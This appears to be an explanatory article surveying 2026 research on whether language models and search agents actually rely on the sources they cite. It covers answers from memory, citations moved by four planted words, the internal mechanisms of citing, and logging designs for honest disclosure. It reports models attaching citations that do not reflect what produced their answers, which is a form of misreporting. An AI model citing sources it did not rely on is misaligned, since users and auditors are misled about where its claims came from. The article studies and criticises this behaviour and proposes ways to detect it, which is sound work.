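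The share of answers from memory was 1.2% for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, 13.3% for Qwen2.5-14B and 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. For Qwen2.5-14B, it rose from 8.5% when the researchers changed dates by two to five years to 17.6% when they changed them by more than a century, so the model followed a page more readily when the error was plausible. An earlier version of the test gave rates about twice as high because the researchers had changed the years in the text but not in the titles, so a model could still read the right year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics".

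In these tests, it would usually have been right to infer that the number came from the passages. But the researchers had made the passages disagree with the model's memory, and on the web the two mostly agree. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without any passages in 220 of 425 cases, and it followed the altered passages in 191 of those 220. If the passages had not been altered, either they or the model's memory would have been enough to produce the answer, so it could not have been attributed to just one of them.

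The four largest models attached citations to 89% to 100% of the answers they gave from memory, about as often as to their other answers. Abbas and colleagues also report that a standard program for checking whether a source supports an answer did no better than chance at identifying the answers from memory. They explain that models choose citations that agree with what they have written, which no support check could detect. That argument is sound for ordinary pages, but their experiment doesn't demonstrate it. They had removed the true number from every passage, so the citations for answers from memory pointed to text that contradicted those answers. A good checker should have caught nearly all of them, but this one apparently missed the different numbers.

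In about a quarter of its cases, Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model, produced an answer with both the number from the passage and the one from its own memory, along with an objection that the source seemed wrong. This is better than either outcome the researchers had planned for, because the user can see which number came from the page and which came from the model.

### Moving a citation with four words

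Wallat and colleagues tested citations another way. They argue that adding irrelevant text shouldn't change which document a model cites if the answer stays the same. They took short phrases from the answers of Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model built for answering from documents, and appended them to other documents. When the model made the same statement again, it cited the altered document in 12% of cases if the document was a random one, and in 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited.

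In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test in September 2026 with smaller models and a better control. When asked who plays the Joker in the film *The Dark Knight*, the model answered "Heath Ledger" and correctly cited the passage about him. They then took a plot summary of a Batman television episode, which mentioned neither Ledger nor the film, and added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode summary instead, although the passage about Ledger was still in its input.

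The test has three steps:

1. The model answers a question from five passages and ends every sentence with exactly one citation.
2. The researchers take the four consecutive words with the most letters from one sentence and append them to a passage that the model didn't cite for it.
3. The model answers again. A program finds the sentence closest in wording to the original and checks whether it now cites the altered passage.

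The model might have cited that passage anyway, so Khan and Bhuyan subtract a control in which they plant nothing:

effect = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | nothing planted)

In the main version of the test, the control is zero by design. Removing the four words restores the original input, and the model would repeat its original answer because it always chose the most probable next token. A different version shows why the control matters. The researchers planted words in a passage that the model had already cited for another sentence, and counted a citation anywhere in the new answer. The model cited the passage every time with nothing planted and in 79% to 90% of cases with the words planted, so the planted words had made a citation less likely.

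Khan and Bhuyan tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and three search agents that other researchers had trained from it by rewarding correct final answers. The table shows how often the planted words moved the citation in the main version:

| Questions | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
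| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The training didn't make citations more faithful. The only statistically significant difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search did 3.0 percentage points worse than the base model. The experiment could reliably detect only changes of about seven points or more, so it could have missed a small improvement. The result is unsurprising because the rewards didn't penalize an agent for citing the wrong passage for a right answer. Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding the test to the training and penalizing the agent whenever a citation follows the planted words.

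The low rates on RAGTruth show that a single number for a model can be misleading. RAGTruth's passages come from the wider web and its answers are longer, while the other three sets use Wikipedia. The researchers can't tell which difference explains the low rates.

Khan and Bhuyan describe the 14% as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven, but the test measures only how often four planted words can move a citation. The original citation may still have been faithful, since the model may well have learned the answer from the Ledger passage the first time. A model that answers from memory would also pass if its citation happened to stay in place. They acknowledge a more charitable reading as well. The altered passage does contain words from the answer, so a model told to use the passages could be following its instructions clumsily.

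The models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters, and worked from five fixed passages. The three agents had learned to run their own searches over several rounds, which this experiment didn't allow. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. A large agent that chooses its own web pages could do better or worse.

### Citation inside a model

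Tests of a model's outputs can't show what makes it attach a citation. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) examined the internal workings of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked it simple questions, such as the capital of Uganda, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They copied internal values from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more likely to open a citation or to end the sentence.

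Many parts of the network contributed to the citation. The word "Uganda" in the question is identical in both runs, yet copying the internal values at that word from one run to the other was enough to restore or break the citation. Those values apparently encoded that the name also occurred in the document. The values at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most decisive. The model therefore seems to cite largely because a name in the question matches a name in the document, and this process may run alongside the one that produces the answer.

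The researchers could also increase or reduce citing. Making the parts they had identified 20% stronger restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly changed the answers. Weakening other parts removed 9 of 13 citations that shouldn't have been there.

This fits the Heath Ledger example, where matching words were enough to produce a citation. But the study covers one small model and mostly questions with a single short document. Van Dort and Heuss didn't trace how the model produced its answers, so they can't rule out that answering and citing rely on much of the same internal processing.

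### Searching for confirmation

An agent that chooses its own searches can rely on memory before it has found any page to cite. *LiveBrowseComp* (May 2026) examined this with questions from BrowseComp, a test meant to require long web searches. Without any tools, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts, so it could begin many searches with a good guess.

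The researchers then traced where the key information in each search query first appeared. For every model they examined, more than half of the queries started from the model's own reasoning rather than from anything it had retrieved. The share rose above 60% in later rounds, when one might expect the agent to be following leads from its reading. When a search returned evidence for the right answer, the models used it between 24.7% (GLM-5.1) and 32.2% (DeepSeek V3.2) of the time. Evidence counted as used if it appeared in the model's reasoning or answer within the next three rounds, so the count may miss evidence that a model came back to later.

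An agent can reasonably base a query on a guess, which may lead to the right page quickly, but it should revise the guess if the pages don't support it. To test this, the researchers removed every document that supported the right answer and left only irrelevant and misleading ones. The average score of six models fell to 6.2%, compared with 26.1% without any search.

The researchers treat this as a failure because they think a robust agent would have kept its plausible answer, but it isn't clear that an agent should do so. An agent that declined to answer after finding no support for its guess would also lose points, although that could be the more honest result for the tenant. The misleading documents may also have persuaded some models of a wrong answer, which would be a failure to judge sources rather than a sign of too much reliance on memory.

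The researchers also wrote 335 new questions, each depending on an obscure fact from the previous 90 days. Without search, every model scored below 2%. With search, GPT-5.4 scored 43.2%, compared with 72.1% on BrowseComp, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 41.4%, compared with 69.3%. People solved about 30% of each set, which suggests that the new questions weren't much harder to research. Evidently, part of the models' BrowseComp scores came from what they already knew. An evaluator testing whether an agent uses its sources should therefore ask questions the agent can't answer from memory.

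### Designs for honest disclosure

*DEEPRUBRIC* instructs its agent to cite only the identifiers of results that its tools returned, which ties the citations to the log. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's research agent may have had fewer unexplained dead links than Google's because it could similarly cite only pages it had visited, though outsiders can't check this.

Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool State to Scientific Action*, use a stricter rule for agents that judge biomedical claims. Their software records retrieved documents, read documents and cited sentences separately, and checks that each cited sentence comes from a document the agent has read. An agent can still cite a sentence that doesn't support the claim. In one case, Gemma 3 4B judged a claim about how a protein becomes active when nerve cells die. It gave the correct verdict, "support", in two runs with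 slightly different search scores. It cited a sentence about how cells recycle their parts in one run, and a sentence about how cells sense the size of microbes in the other. The agent had read both sentences, but neither supported the claim.

A claim-by-claim record goes further by storing the evidence for each statement. Rasheed and colleagues propose a graph that links every claim to its sources through the steps of reasoning in between. Each source entry holds an address, an excerpt and a time, and each link is marked as supporting, contradicting or refining. One of their scores for such a record, soundness, is much the same as citation precision. Two others go further:

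coverage = claims with a complete path to a source / all claims

contradiction transparency = conflicts that the agent reports / all conflicts between its sources

A fourth measure is the average time an expert needs to check a claim. To calculate contradiction transparency, someone has to find all the conflicts first.

This record still wouldn't show that the agent relied on its sources. Soundness measures whether the evidence supports the claims, so a model could answer from memory, fill in the graph afterwards and get a perfect score. Rasheed and colleagues want the checks to run while the agent is writing, which helps. If the software also saved and timestamped each excerpt when the agent read the page, an auditor could at least see that the agent read the evidence before it answered.

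Developers have to rerun the model with different evidence to test whether it relied on a source. *ProvenAI* (2026) removes each source in turn and checks whether the answer or its citations change. It scores this separately from whether the answer is correct and the citations match the expected documents. *CiteShade* (2026) uses removal to flag answers in which an uncited source had more influence than the cited one. With three sources, this takes four runs per answer, and on models that cite readily, one setting wrongly flagged 28% to 45% of clean answers with citations. Removal also misses reliance when sources overlap. An agent that took the limit from the ministry's page will give the same limit without that page if it still has the encyclopedia. Changing the limit forces a clearer choice, but the developer has to change it on every page. These tests are more practical for a sample of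 answers than for each one.

Separate lists of opened and cited pages cost much less. They would show the tenant that the agent had opened a newer page and left it out. A long list of opened pages can also mislead, because it looks like thorough research even if most of the pages had no effect. The list should therefore record how much of each page the agent saw and what it used the page for. For the question about deposits, it might look like this invented example:

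| Source | What the agent saw | Use in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Housing ministry's page | Full text, fetched on 5 December | Cited for the two-month limit |
| Last month's news report | Full text, fetched on 5 December | Cited for the planned change |
| Deposit law | Nothing; the request failed | Cited in the ministry's page |
| Encyclopedia entry | First half only | Compared with the ministry's page; not cited |
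| Letting agency's post from 2017 | Search extract only | Rejected as out of date |

Others can check such a list only if companies make the logs available, and access is currently patchy. *PatchScout* (2026) reports that Claude's research mode gave no statistics on its tool calls, but that the researchers could extract the addresses Gemini's research mode had visited. Singha Roy and colleagues found no browsing steps in Gemini's output, though the two studies may have used different versions or interfaces. Tests that compare an agent's written statements, such as "I checked the legislation", with the log seem to be even rarer than counts of opened links.

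Software can fill in the first two columns of the tenant's list without input from the model. The third column is the model's own account of what it did, so the historian's questions about good faith and accuracy apply to it.
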